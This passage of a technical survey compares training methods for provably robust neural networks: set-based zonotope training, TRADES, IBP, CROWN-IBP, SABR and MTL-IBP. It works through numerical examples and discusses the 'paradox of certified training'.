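Next, the program differentiates the loss with respect to the output enclosure. The gradient has the format of a zonotope, with a centre $c'$ and a matrix $G'$. The centre is the usual cross-entropy gradient times 0.9, which gives $(-0.247,\ 0.247)$, so raising the correct logit would lower the loss and raising the other would increase it. The matrix $G'$ is 0.169 times $G$.

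Backpropagation carries $c'$ and $G'$ through the layers in reverse. At a linear layer, both are multiplied by the transposed weight matrix, as in ordinary training. A nonlinear layer is more complicated because its slope and error band depend on the set that enters it. For a ReLU whose input range crosses zero, with centre $p$ and a row of generators $g$, the formula of Koller and colleagues reduces to

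$$\lambda\,(c', G') \;+\; (c'p + G'g^\top)\,\nabla\lambda \;+\; (c' + G'_{\text{new}})\,\nabla\mu$$

Here $c'$ and $G'$ are the entries for this unit, $G'_{\text{new}}$ is the entry for its error band, and $\nabla$ is the derivative with respect to $p$ and $g$. The first term passes the gradient back along the sloping line. The second accounts for the change in the line's slope when the range moves or widens, and the third accounts for the change in the error band. For tanh and the sigmoid, the upper and lower errors have separate derivatives.

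The first ReLU is active over the whole set, so it passes its gradients back unchanged. At the second ReLU, the first term alone would give the centre a gradient of 0.201, and the slope and band terms raise it to 0.222. For the generator from the first input, they raise the gradient from 0.045 to 0.072. Most of this second increase comes from the accuracy term, because a wider range raises the centre of the wrong class's logit and so increases the loss at the centre. For an undecided ReLU that feeds the correct class, the accuracy term's contribution would have the opposite sign, because a wider range would reduce that loss.

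Finally, the program updates each weight matrix. If $h$ and $H$ are the centre and generators of the set that entered the layer, the gradient is the sum of two outer products:

$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = c'h^\top + G'H^\top$$

In the example, this is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.247 & -0.124 \\ 0.222 & 0.111 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.027 & 0.027 \\ 0.029 & -0.029 \end{pmatrix}$$

The update subtracts a small multiple of this sum. Subtracting the first matrix raises both weights of the unit for the correct class and lowers both weights of the other unit. The second matrix has the same signs as the weights, which are 1, 1, 1 and $-1$, so subtracting it moves every weight towards zero. This resembles weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, but here how much each weight shrinks depends on how far it spreads the set. The gradient for the constants $b$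 is $c'$, because adding a constant moves a set without widening it.

### What a gradient set adds

Koller and colleagues call the pair $(c', G')$ a gradient set and say their method is the first to train with one. Each choice of weights $\beta$ selects an output $c + G\beta$ and a gradient $c' + G'\beta$, so different points of the enclosure have different gradients. For the F-radius, following the negative gradient moves each output towards the centre, and outputs further from it move more.

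All the points share one set of network weights, however, so the program has to combine their gradients into a single matrix. Suppose again that coin tosses set each $\beta_j$ to $-1$ or 1. At each resulting point, the ordinary weight gradient is the outer product $(c' + G'\beta)(h + H\beta)^\top$ of the gradient and the layer input. Training uses only the average of these weight gradients over all the tosses. The mixed terms cancel in that average, leaving exactly $c'h^\top + G'H^\top$.

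The formula also follows from the ordinary chain rule if we treat the centre and generators as variables, which is how Koller and colleagues prove it. Automatic differentiation would produce the same matrix from the loss alone. The gradient set therefore adds no information that an ordinary gradient would lack, but it is a useful way to organise the calculation, and the explicit formulas let a GPU process a whole batch of sets at once.

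Training through zonotopes also predates this method. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, trained large networks by differentiating set computations, and used the output set to bound the worst-case loss. In an early version of their paper, Koller and colleagues claimed the first "end-to-end set-based training procedure", but in the published version they claim only the first use of gradient sets.

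A penalty on the size of the output set has precedents too. *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models* (2020) backpropagates through zonotopes and uses two different penalties. For regression, where the output is a number and not a class, the loss is

$$L_{\text{val}} + \max\big(0,\ \max_a l_a - l_{\text{in}}\big)$$

where $L_{\text{val}}$ is an ordinary regression loss, $l_a$ is the width of the enclosure in output $a$, and $l_{\text{in}}$ is the width of the input set. The penalty applies only when the widest output range exceeds the input range. If the two logits of the example were regression outputs, their widths at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ would be 1.6 and 1.54, the input width would be 0.8, and the penalty would be 0.8.

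For classifiers, the same paper penalises the amount by which the lowest provable margin falls below zero, but only if the network classifies the original input correctly. In the example, the proof succeeds at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ with a margin of 0.05, so the penalty is zero. At $\varepsilon = 0.45$, the penalty is 0.1. The F-radius remains positive even when the proof succeeds.

These earlier experiments were much smaller, with at most 60 units per layer and image classifiers that received 30 numbers per image instead of 784 pixels. On two regression datasets, the size penalty produced smaller output sets but raised the test error from 0.20 to 0.24 for predicting the age of abalone and from 0.12 to 0.18 for predicting aerofoil noise. *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models* describes this as no significant loss of accuracy, which is hard to accept when the aerofoil error rose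 by 50%.

Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, penalised set sizes on larger image classifiers, using intervals. They started from interval bound propagation (IBP) and added the squared widths of the intervals at every layer:

$$\sum_{k} \|\overline{z}_k - \underline{z}_k\|^2$$

On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, training with the penalty left more than 20 percentage points fewer test images without a proof than plain IBP did after 100 passes through the data. The final results were similar, so the main benefit was faster and more stable training. When Morawiecki and colleagues increased the radius 2.5 times as quickly as usual on MNIST, training converged with the penalty but not with plain IBP.

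The new contribution of set-based training is therefore narrower than the phrase "gradient set" suggests. Koller and colleagues remove the worst-case bound from the loss and rely on the F-radius of a zonotope for robustness. They also provide tighter enclosures for smooth functions, and their formulas are fast enough for convolutional networks with tens of thousands of units.

### The relation to TRADES

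The set-based loss and TRADES have the same structure. Each adds an accuracy term to a penalty on changes in the output, and neither penalty uses the correct label. The TRADES penalty is the largest cross-entropy between the output at $x$ and the output at a perturbed input, and no value of $\tau$ turns the F-radius into that. TRADES is therefore not a special case of the set-based loss, although Koller and colleagues describe their loss as a generalisation of it.

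The penalties also treat the outputs differently. TRADES uses PGD to search for one harmful input and can miss the worst one, while the enclosure contains every output the network can produce from the perturbed inputs, plus some it can't. TRADES compares class probabilities, which don't change when all the logits rise by the same amount, but the F-radius counts such a change in full.

In the example, changing $\beta_1$ moves both logits in the same direction, by up to 0.4 and 0.325, so the margin moves by at most 0.075. Changing $\beta_2$ moves them in opposite directions by the same amounts, so the margin moves by up to 0.725. Although $\beta_2$ can move the margin nearly ten times as far, each factor contributes 49% of the sum of squares in the F-radius, and their generators receive equally strong gradients. The penalty also applies to changes that increase the margin, and to the logits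 of classes that cannot overtake the correct one.

A network can use some of its capacity to suppress such harmless variation. Computing the F-radius from the differences between logits would remove only the part of it that all logits share. The objection matters little for a controller that outputs physical commands, because any variation in a steering angle affects the vehicle.

### A low loss proves nothing

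Bound-based training minimises an upper bound on the worst loss in the perturbation set. If that bound is small enough, the network is robust at the training example. The set-based loss can be smaller than the worst loss, so a small value does not guarantee robustness. In the example at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the smallest true margin is 0.2, which corresponds to a cross-entropy of 0.598. The zonotope's lower limit of 0.05 on the margin gives an upper bound of 0.668 on the loss. The set-based loss with $\tau = 0.1$ is 0.381, well below the true worst loss.

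The later proofs are still sound, because a verifier checks the finished network separately and its result doesn't depend on the training method. During training, though, a falling loss may reflect smaller sets, better accuracy at the centre, or a change of scale with no effect on robustness.

### Shrinking the outputs without gaining robustness

Halving the last layer's weights and constants changes no classification and no proof, but it halves the F-radius. In the example, the change has the following effects:

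| At ε = 0.4 | Original outputs | Halved outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Margin at the centre | 0.972 | 0.486 |
| Lowest provable margin | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| F-radius | 0.369 | 0.185 |
| Loss with τ = 0.1 | 0.381 | 0.478 |
| Loss with τ = 0.3 | 0.502 | 0.474 |

With $\tau = 0.1$, halving the outputs increases the loss. The network gives the correct class a lower probability, and the resulting rise in cross-entropy at the centre outweighs the reduction in the penalty. With $\tau = 0.3$, halving the outputs lowers the loss, although the network is no better. The crossover in this example is at about $\tau = 0.26$. Only the accuracy term discourages shrinking the outputs, so $\tau$ has to be small enough for the increase in that term to outweigh the reduction in the penalty.

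As the network becomes more confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy approaches zero, while the penalty keeps growing in proportion to the logits. The penalty therefore limits the scale of the outputs, which ordinary cross-entropy training would keep increasing. With $\tau = 0.1$, the loss in the example is lowest when the outputs are 2.2 times their original size and the correct class has a probability of about 89%.

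For the same reason, a small output set is weak evidence of robustness. On MNIST, Koller and colleagues measured an average set size of 1.85 for their set-based network, 4.77 for one trained with IBP and 5.26 for one trained with SABR, a bound-based method that uses smaller boxes. The largest radius they could verify for each image averaged 0.178 for set-based training, 0.186 for IBP and 0.179 for SABR. If the smaller sets had come entirely from greater robustness, the radius should have been clearly larger. Some of the reduction probably comes from the scale of the network's outputs. Dividing each set's size by the margin at its centre would show this.

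In the comparison with TRADES, however, the difference in set size is far too large to dismiss as scaling, given that the provable radius also differs by a factor of 2.5. The TRADES network had an average set size of 276 and an average provable radius of only 0.072.

### Training with fewer generators

Koller and colleagues' two ways of reducing the number of generators also change what the loss measures. Propagating the error bands as intervals leaves a CIFAR-10 image with only 3,072 generators for the input and ten for the errors, one per class.

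The enclosure is looser because the errors can no longer cancel. They also contribute more to the F-radius than before, since many small errors in one output now form a single long generator.

To build the smaller input zonotope, Koller and colleagues run $k$ attacks on an input $x$, for instance with FGSM, and obtain the shifts $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_k$. The input set is then

$$\mathcal{X} = \Big\{\, x + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\delta_i + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\,\delta_i \ :\ -1 \le \beta_i \le 1 \,\Big\}$$

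The input set's centre is the average attack, and each attack contributes one generator. SABR had already used single attacks to place small boxes. Smaller input sets reduce relaxation error, which can dominate the loss and make a network needlessly insensitive to its inputs.

This set need not cover the whole perturbation set and can extend beyond it. It always contains $x$, which corresponds to setting every $\beta_i$ to $-1$. Setting them all to 1 gives $x$ plus twice the average attack, which can lie well outside the box. With more than two attacks, the set may exclude the attacks, because each $\delta_i$ has a weight of at most $2/k$.

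For the small network at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, suppose two attacks find the shifts $(0.4,\ -0.4)$ and $(-0.4,\ -0.4)$. Both reach the smallest true margin of 0.2. The resulting set is a diamond with corners at $(1,\ 0.5)$, $(1.4,\ 0.1)$, $(1,\ -0.3)$ and $(0.6,\ 0.1)$. It covers a quarter of the box, and half of the diamond lies outside the box. The margin at the corner $(1,\ -0.3)$ is $-0.6$, so the network misclassifies that point, but the robustness requirement doesn't include it.

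Such a set also changes the accuracy term, which now measures accuracy around the average attack instead of around $x$. Even with $\tau = 0$, the method is therefore close to adversarial training. An improvement over ordinary training could come from the attacks rather than from the size penalty.

The paper's appendix only partly specifies which experiments used attack-built sets. The printed algorithm starts from the full box. One MNIST experiment compares the box with a set built from FGSM attacks. The results for the FGSM set are identical to those for $\tau = 0.1$ in a separate experiment that varies $\tau$, so the $\tau$ experiment evidently used attack-built sets too. The appendix does not specify the input sets for the main comparison with TRADES, IBP and SABR.

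The running times suggest that the main comparison used them too. Full-box verification took about 30 minutes for 10,000 digits. At that speed, a forward pass over the 60,000 training digits would take about three hours, but one round of training on the same type of network took 61 seconds. Carrying the errors as intervals explains some of this difference, but probably not all of it. The verified accuracies are valid either way, because the final proofs use the full box.

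## Training on a worst-case bound instead

Bound-based training, which most of the literature calls certified training, also passes a set through the network, but uses it only to bound how small the margin over each rival class could become. It then minimises the cross-entropy at those margins. At least in its original form, this loss carries a guarantee that the set-based loss does not.

Let $m_i(x')$ be the margin of the correct class over class $i$ at the input $x'$, and let $\underline{m}_i$ be a lower limit on that margin over the whole perturbation set. The cross-entropy depends only on the margins, and the bound loss replaces each margin with its lower limit:

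$$L(f(x'), y) = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-m_i(x')}\Big), \qquad L_{\text{bound}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-\underline{m}_i}\Big)$$

Each exponential grows as its margin shrinks, and $\underline{m}_i \le m_i(x')$ for every $x'$ in the set, so every term in the second sum is at least as large as its counterpart in the first. The bound loss is therefore at least as large as the worst loss. If the bound loss is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, its exponentials sum to less than 1, so every $\underline{m}_i$ is positive and the network is provably robust at that example.

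The bound can overestimate the worst loss even when every $\underline{m}_i$ is exact. With more than two classes, different rival classes may come closest at different inputs, but the formula combines all the smallest margins as if one input produced them. A low bound limits the worst loss, but minimising the bound doesn't necessarily minimise the worst loss, because another network could have a lower worst loss and a higher bound. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) therefore overstate the result in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* when they write that minimising the bound guarantees that the worst loss is minimised too.

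### Three ways to compute the bound

DiffAI (Mirman and colleagues, 2018) can use zonotopes. It computes the lowest margin from the centre and generators of the output enclosure, as in the final check of a proof. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the bound term depends only on the strongest rival and has a weight of 0.1 next to the ordinary loss. For the small network with two ReLUs at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the zonotope's lowest margin of 0.05 gives an upper bound of 0.668 on the true worst loss of 0.598.

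Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses intervals instead. DiffAI had already tried them, but Gowal and colleagues made them work much better with a different loss, a tighter treatment of the last layer and a gradual training schedule. The loss uses worst-case logits, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. In the example these logits are 0.7 for the correct class and 1.3 for the other, so the margin is $-0.6$ and the bound loss is 1.037, far above the true worst loss.

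Training can adapt a network to such loose bounds, but the network may then verify well only with the verifier used in training. Zhang and colleagues (not the team that proposed TRADES) trained digit classifiers with IBP and verified them at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ with both IBP and CROWN, which bounds each ReLU with straight lines and is typically much tighter. IBP failed to prove robustness for 10.7% of the test digits, while CROWN failed for 65.3%. Fast-verified accuracy therefore depends on which single-pass verifier the tester chooses.

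Zhang and colleagues' own method, CROWN-IBP, combines the two techniques. A forward pass with intervals first gives the input range of every ReLU. A backward pass then works from the margin to the network's input, replacing each ReLU whose input could be negative or positive with a straight line. The line lies below the ReLU's graph if a larger output would raise the margin, and above it otherwise. This gives a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the network's input, so its minimum over a box is easy to compute.

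In the example, $h_1$ equals $x_1 + x_2$ throughout the box. The wrong logit $h_2$ lowers the margin, so the method uses the line above its graph, $0.8125(x_1 - x_2) + 0.244$. Subtracting this line from $h_1$ gives

$$m \ge 0.1875\,x_1 + 1.8125\,x_2 - 0.244$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $(0.6,\ 0.1)$, where it equals 0.05. This matches the zonotope's bound because both methods use the same upper line. The backward pass takes about as much computation as one ordinary pass per class. Full CROWN is much slower because it repeats the backward pass for every hidden unit.

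CROWN-IBP starts training with these tighter limits and gradually replaces them with intervals:

$$\underline{m} = \beta\,\underline{m}_{\text{CROWN-IBP}} + (1-\beta)\,\underline{m}_{\text{IBP}}$$

A weighted average of two valid lower limits is also a valid lower limit, so the loss remains an upper bound throughout training. The weight $\beta$ usually falls from 1 to 0, because looser bounds can be easier to train with. Zhang and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 1 for CIFAR-10 at the small radius of 2/255.

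### Combining bounds with attacks

Researchers began using attacks in bound-based training early on. According to Zhang and colleagues, who corresponded with Gowal and colleagues, the best CIFAR-10 result for IBP at 8/255 required an additional PGD loss. Interval verification failed on 68.4% of the images with this loss and 73.5% without it. Later methods combine bounds and attacks by design.

COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training), which Balunović and Vechev introduced in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, passes a zonotope through only part of the network. An attack then searches that zonotope for hidden values that lead to a large loss, and training updates the remaining layers using those values. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) calls them latent adversarial examples. The procedure moves through the network layer by layer, which adds considerable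 computation.

Some latent examples don't correspond to any real input. If the search in the small network runs after the ReLUs, it can select $h_1 = 0.7$ and $h_2 = 0.65$, with a margin of 0.05. The only input in the box with $h_1 = 0.7$ is $(0.6,\ 0.1)$, where $h_2$ is 0.5. The zonotope contains every reachable hidden value, so the largest loss inside it would be an upper bound. But a gradient search may miss that maximum, so COLT's training loss isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound.

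SABR (small adversarial bounding regions) still uses intervals but applies them to a smaller box. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) first run PGD to find a harmful input. They then place a box of radius $\rho\varepsilon$ around that input, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1, shifting it just far enough to stay inside the perturbation set. Finally, they compute the IBP loss on this box. A ratio $\rho$ near 0 gives adversarial training, and a ratio of 1 gives IBP.

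Shrinking the input box matters because intervals widen quickly. Müller and colleagues measured interval widths growing by a factor of 10 to 100 in most linear and convolutional layers. They also showed that when a ReLU layer's inputs are more often negative than positive, the average output width grows more than proportionally with the input width. Shrinking the input box to a tenth of its width can therefore shrink the output to less than a tenth.

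In the example, PGD reaches $(1,\ 0.1)$, where the margin has its true minimum of 0.2. With a ratio of 0.25, SABR centres a box of radius 0.1 on $(1,\ 0.2)$. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0 on the margin in this box, so the loss is 0.693.

MTL-IBP, from De Palma and colleagues, adds the attack loss and the IBP loss instead of shrinking the box:

$$L_{\text{MTL}} = (1-\alpha)\,L(f(x_{\text{adv}}), y) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

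Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the input the attack finds. The best values of $\alpha$ on CIFAR-10 were between 0.001 and 0.01 at a radius of 2/255 and about 0.5 at 8/255. The name comes from multi-task learning, since the formula treats resistance to attacks and provable robustness as two tasks. The same sum appeared earlier in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* as a baseline with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5.

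The losses of SABR and MTL-IBP always lie between the attack loss and the IBP loss. If the attack finds the worst input, both are therefore at least as large as the worst loss. If the attack misses it, they can be smaller. Suppose the attack on the small network had stopped at $(1.4,\ 0.5)$, where the margin is still 1. The SABR loss with a ratio of 0.25 would then be 0.437, and the MTL-IBP loss with $\alpha = 0.25$ would be 0.494, both below the true worst loss of 0.598.

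PGD would not stop there in such a simple network, but in larger ones it can miss perturbations that cause a misclassification. In an example from Gowal and colleagues, a small convolutional network still classified a handwritten eight correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points, but an exhaustive search found a permitted perturbation that made the network classify it as a two.

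Neither term of the MTL-IBP loss is negative, so dividing the total by $\alpha$ always gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. At $\alpha = 0.005$, this multiplies the total by 200, which usually makes the bound useless.

Training does not seem to require a true upper bound. De Palma and colleagues estimated the worst loss on 100 validation images by running a branch-and-bound verifier for 15 seconds on each logit difference. The networks with the best balance of clean and robust loss came from training losses that were, on average, above this estimate at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. As in set-based training, the guarantee comes from the separate proof on the finished network. When Kaulen and colleagues retuned and compared the methods, SABR generally did best at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP at high verified accuracy.

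### Keeping the bounds under control

Bound-based training is most fragile at the start, when the weights are random. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated how much interval widths grow from one layer to the next. If each unit has $n$ inputs and the average size of a weight is $\mathbb{E}|W|$, the widths change by an average factor of

$$\frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W|$$

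The factor of one half comes from the ReLU. With Xavier initialisation, a common default for random starting weights, the intervals widen by a factor of $\sqrt{n}/4$, which is about 45 in a layer with $n = 32{,}768$ inputs per unit.

The oldest remedy is a ramp-up schedule. Gowal and colleagues start with $\varepsilon = 0$, where the bound loss equals the ordinary loss, and slowly raise $\varepsilon$ to its target. The final training radius may exceed the radius used in testing. They also mix in the clean loss:

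$$\kappa\,L(f(x), y) + (1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

The weight $\kappa$ starts at 1 and falls to 0.5. With this mixture, the total is no longer guaranteed to exceed the worst loss, but twice the total is guaranteed to exceed it when $\kappa = 0.5$.

The final value of $\kappa$ affects the balance between clean and verified accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with CROWN-IBP at 8/255. When $\kappa$ fell from 1 to 0.5 during training, the clean error was 45.5% and the verified error (the share of images without a proof) was 69.6%. With no clean loss at any stage, the clean error rose to 54.0% and the verified error fell to 66.9%.

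These early schedules needed up to 3,200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data. Shi and colleagues reduced this to 160 with several changes. They drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n$, which makes the average growth factor exactly 1. They also added batch normalisation after every layer to rescale its values to a stable mean and variance.

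IBP also favours inactive ReLUs, because a unit that outputs zero for every perturbed input has an interval of zero width. A network with too many inactive units has little capacity left for classification. Batch normalisation moves the intervals back towards zero, which keeps more units in use.

During ramp-up, training adds two penalties, one on layers whose average interval is much wider than the input's and one on large imbalances between active and inactive units. Both fade out as $\varepsilon$ approaches its target.

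The components help mainly in combination. On CIFAR-10 with 160 passes, plain IBP without batch normalisation had a verified error of 69.4%. Full batch normalisation reduced it to 67.0%. Adding only the new initialisation then raised it to 67.6%, while adding the initialisation with both penalties lowered it to 65.6%. Shi and colleagues warn that without batch normalisation, training can satisfy the width penalty just by making the network's outputs small. The F-radius can be reduced in the same way.

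Training details such as initialisation can matter as much as the loss. At 8/255, the baseline in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* reached 26.2% verified accuracy with intervals. De Palma and colleagues reached 34.6% with the equivalent loss and the same $\alpha$. They attribute the difference to their use of Shi and colleagues' initialisation and penalties, and to the baseline's layer-by-layer training. Comparing set-based training with IBP is therefore informative only if the IBP networks were also trained with that initialisation and those penalties.

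### One output set under different losses

The following losses all apply to the small network at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, with the attack at the true worst input:

| Loss | What it evaluates | Lowest margin used | Value | Always at least the worst loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | one attacked input | 0.2 | 0.598 | No |
| DiffAI, bound term | zonotope for the full box | 0.05 | 0.668 | Yes |
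| IBP | intervals for the full box | −0.6 | 1.037 | Yes |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | linear bound for the full box | 0.05 | 0.668 | Yes |
| COLT | one point in a zonotope | 0.05 | 0.668 | No |
| SABR, ratio 0.25 | intervals for a small box | 0 | 0.693 | No |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.25 | attacked input and full box | 0.2 and −0.6 | 0.708 | No |
| Set-based, τ = 0.1 | centre and size of a zonotope | none | 0.381 | No |

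All these losses push the correct logit up and the other one down, but they do so at different points. PGD training does this at $(1.1,\ 0.9)$, an output the network can produce. IBP does it at $(0.7,\ 1.3)$, an output the network cannot produce, and pushes harder because the wrong logit is higher there. The set-based loss does it at the centre of the enclosure, where the network is already fairly confident.

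The two losses differ most in their effect on the width of the set. The zonotope's first generator, $(0.4,\ 0.325)$, affects the lowest margin only through the difference between its entries. Minimising the zonotope bound lowers 0.4 and raises 0.325. If the entries became equal, the generator would move both logits by the same amount and leave the margin unchanged. The F-radius penalty lowers both entries, so the two losses push the second entry in opposite directions.

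For the second generator, $(0.4,\ -0.325)$, both losses push the entries towards zero, because this input moves the logits apart. The F-radius pushes harder on longer generators, while the bound loss pushes equally on every entry, so the bound loss puts relatively more weight on small relaxation errors.

The losses also differ in what they leave out. IBP does not account for dependencies between the logits or for variation that can only increase the margin. SABR's interval computation covers only its small box. The F-radius does not depend on the position of the decision boundary, and unlike a bound loss, an F-radius penalty keeps shrinking the set once all the provable margins are large.

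Halving the small network's outputs always halves the F-radius, but its effect on a bound loss depends on whether the bound proves robustness. The zonotope bound does, so halving the outputs shrinks the proven margin and raises the loss from 0.668 to 0.681. The IBP bound does not, and its loss falls from 1.037 to 0.854.

A tighter bound does not always give a better direction for training. For example, training on the zonotope bound would move the weight between $x_2$ and the wrong logit from $-1$ towards zero. Changing it to $-0.9$ raises the provable margin from 0.05 to 0.08 because the relaxation error shrinks, but lowers the true smallest margin from 0.20 to 0.19. IBP, PGD training and the full set-based loss all push this weight away from zero. Training on a bound makes a network easier to prove robust, but it can also make the network less robust.

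Set-based training differs from DiffAI, IBP and SABR in its loss, which determines whether training shrinks the entire set or only the parts that could lower the margin. Koller and colleagues instead contrast their gradient set with the "single gradient" of these methods, but by their own definition, differentiating DiffAI's bound with respect to the zonotope also gives a gradient set.

### Other uses and longer inputs

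*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) applies the same bounds beyond image classifiers, to train variational autoencoders, which compress an input into a probability distribution and reconstruct it from a sample. In a preliminary CIFAR-10 test at 8/255, replacing the full input box with a SABR-style box a tenth as wide improved the score on ordinary inputs by 0.0008 and the certified score by only 0.0002.

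Bounds can also keep networks trained against single-step attacks, such as FGSM, from losing their resistance to PGD. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) does this with Exp-IBP, which multiplies powers of the attack and IBP losses instead of adding the two losses. The paper also proposes a substitute for the IBP term that takes less compute, needing only one network evaluation.

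Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, extended interval training to models that read text of any length. These models keep a fixed-size memory and update it after each token (a word or piece of a word). In Mamba and minGRU, two such designs, every number $h$ in the memory follows

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad 0 \le a_t < 1$$

where $a_t$ controls how much the model retains and $u_t$ is the new contribution. Because $a_t$ is never negative, intervals lose no further precision from step to step once the ranges of $a_t$ and $u_t$ are known. Models that rotate their memory are different. Xie and Alanwar give a two-dimensional example in which the true states stay bounded but the interval radius is $2.5\,\varepsilon\,(1.2^t - 1)$, which grows without limit.

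Training on texts of limited length can reduce the robust loss by slowing down the model's memory, without making the model robust to long texts. In Mamba and minGRU, the new contribution to the state shrinks in proportion to $1 - a_t$, so perturbations in a short text have little effect on a number in the state that changes very slowly. With $a = 0.9999$ and steady perturbations, the interval reaches only about 5% of its final width after 512 tokens.

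Xie and Alanwar closed this loophole by computing a bound that covers any number of repetitions of a fixed passage and including it in the loss from the start of training. They trained two-layer models to classify film reviews, allowed synonym substitutions, and in the main test limited the memory's time constant to 512 tokens. The minGRU models reached 83.7% clean accuracy. Their classification was provably correct after any number of copies of the passage for 72.2% of the reviews, which was 2.8 percentage points lower than for the review alone. With Mamba, 99% of the proofs for the review alone still held when the passage was repeated, but clean accuracy was below 78% in two of three training runs.

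"Unbounded" has a narrow meaning here because the passage must repeat, although the substitutions can differ between copies. A broader certificate allows any sequence drawn from a fixed set of tokens. It succeeded for 76% to 85% of reviews when the set contained one token, but for none when it contained 8 or 64. The models with limited memory are also robust partly because they lose information about earlier text. After 4,096 further tokens, they retained no detectable trace of the review.

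## What theory says about loose and tight sets in training

In many experiments, training with intervals gives higher verified accuracy than training with tighter bounds, such as zonotopes. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training, because on a given network one can usually prove more with zonotopes than with intervals, and so would expect training with zonotopes to give higher verified accuracy too. The paradox matters for set-based training because that method relies on zonotopes.

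Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared five ways of bounding a network's outputs. They measured each method's tightness on an ordinarily trained digit classifier. They tried to verify the test digits at 100 radii between 0 and 0.07 and computed the area under the curve of verified accuracy against radius, which is larger for tighter methods. They then trained the same architecture with each method and verified the resulting network with that method at a radius of 0.3.

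| Bounding method | Tightness on an ordinary network | Verified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The hBox (hybrid box) method treats linear layers exactly, as zonotopes do, but replaces the output of each undecided ReLU with an interval. The loosest method produced the best network, 17 percentage points ahead of the one trained with zonotopes.

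In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) checked every network with the same complete verifier, so the choice of verifier does not explain why training with intervals did better than training with CROWN. On digits, intervals beat CROWN by 77.2% to 66.7% at a radius of 0.3, but only by 91.2% to 90.0% at 0.1.

With a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter method could not do worse. Jovanović and colleagues prove that if method A verifies every example that method B verifies, for every choice of weights, then the highest verified accuracy any weights can reach is at least as high for A as for B. They do this by taking the best weights for B and verifying them with A. The theorem applies when comparing hBox with intervals, but not zonotopes with intervals, because a zonotope can be looser than an interval at a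 single ReLU. Based on the table, hBox would have verified at least 86.8% of the digits on the interval-trained network. Training with hBox itself reached only 83.7%, so the optimiser missed better weights.

### Jumps and bends in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues attribute these failures to two properties of the training loss, which they call continuity and sensitivity. A single neuron shows how a bound can be discontinuous. Let

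$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1, \qquad x \in [-1, 1]$$

where $w$ is the trainable parameter. For any $w$ between $-1$ and 1, the smallest output is 1, and intervals give exactly this value. CROWN bounds an undecided ReLU from below with one of two lines, 0 or $x + w$, whichever leaves the smaller area. For $w \le 0$ it uses the first, and its lower bound on $y$ is 1. As soon as $w$ exceeds zero it switches to the second, and the bound drops to $w$, which is close to zero. The gradient on either side of the jump gives no warning of it.

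The zonotope's lower bound, $(1 + w^2)/2$, falls to 0.5 at $w = 0$ but is continuous. Jovanović and colleagues prove that interval and DeepZ bounds are continuous in the weights of any ReLU network. The bounds of the other three methods can be discontinuous.

To define sensitivity, they shift the first layer's weights by a distance $\delta$ along the gradient and write the output bound as a ratio of two polynomials in $\delta$. The sensitivity is the highest degree that can occur. For intervals and hBox it is 1. For zonotopes and CROWN it can be as high as

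$$2 \cdot 3^{B} M^{B+1}$$

where $M$ is the number of units in each layer and $B$ is one less than the number of ReLU layers. With two ReLU layers of 100 units, this is 60,000. CROWN-IBP with $\beta = 1$ reaches 20,100. Functions of high degree can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck. However, for these methods the formulas give only upper limits, and they ignore the coefficients. A polynomial of degree 60,000 is almost a straight line if its higher coefficients are tiny.

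Intervals are the only one of the five methods whose loss is both continuous and insensitive, which fits their success. But these two properties do not predict how the other methods rank. CROWN-IBP, which lacks both, reached 70.5% on a fully connected digit classifier, while hBox and zonotopes, which each lack only one, reached 57.0% and 64.2%. On a fully connected classifier of clothing images, CROWN-IBP even beat intervals, by 41.1% to 40.4%.

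The best evidence that jumps cause harm comes from a more controlled experiment, in which Jovanović and colleagues loosened interval bounds before every ReLU by an amount that jumps as the bounds change. They varied the number of jumps while keeping the tightness about the same. In one series, digit classifiers reached 78.3% with the fewest jumps, 68.0% with 100 times as many and 24.9% with 300 times as many. A looser version with no jumps reached 73.4%. Tightness therefore helps, as long as it does not bring too many jumps.

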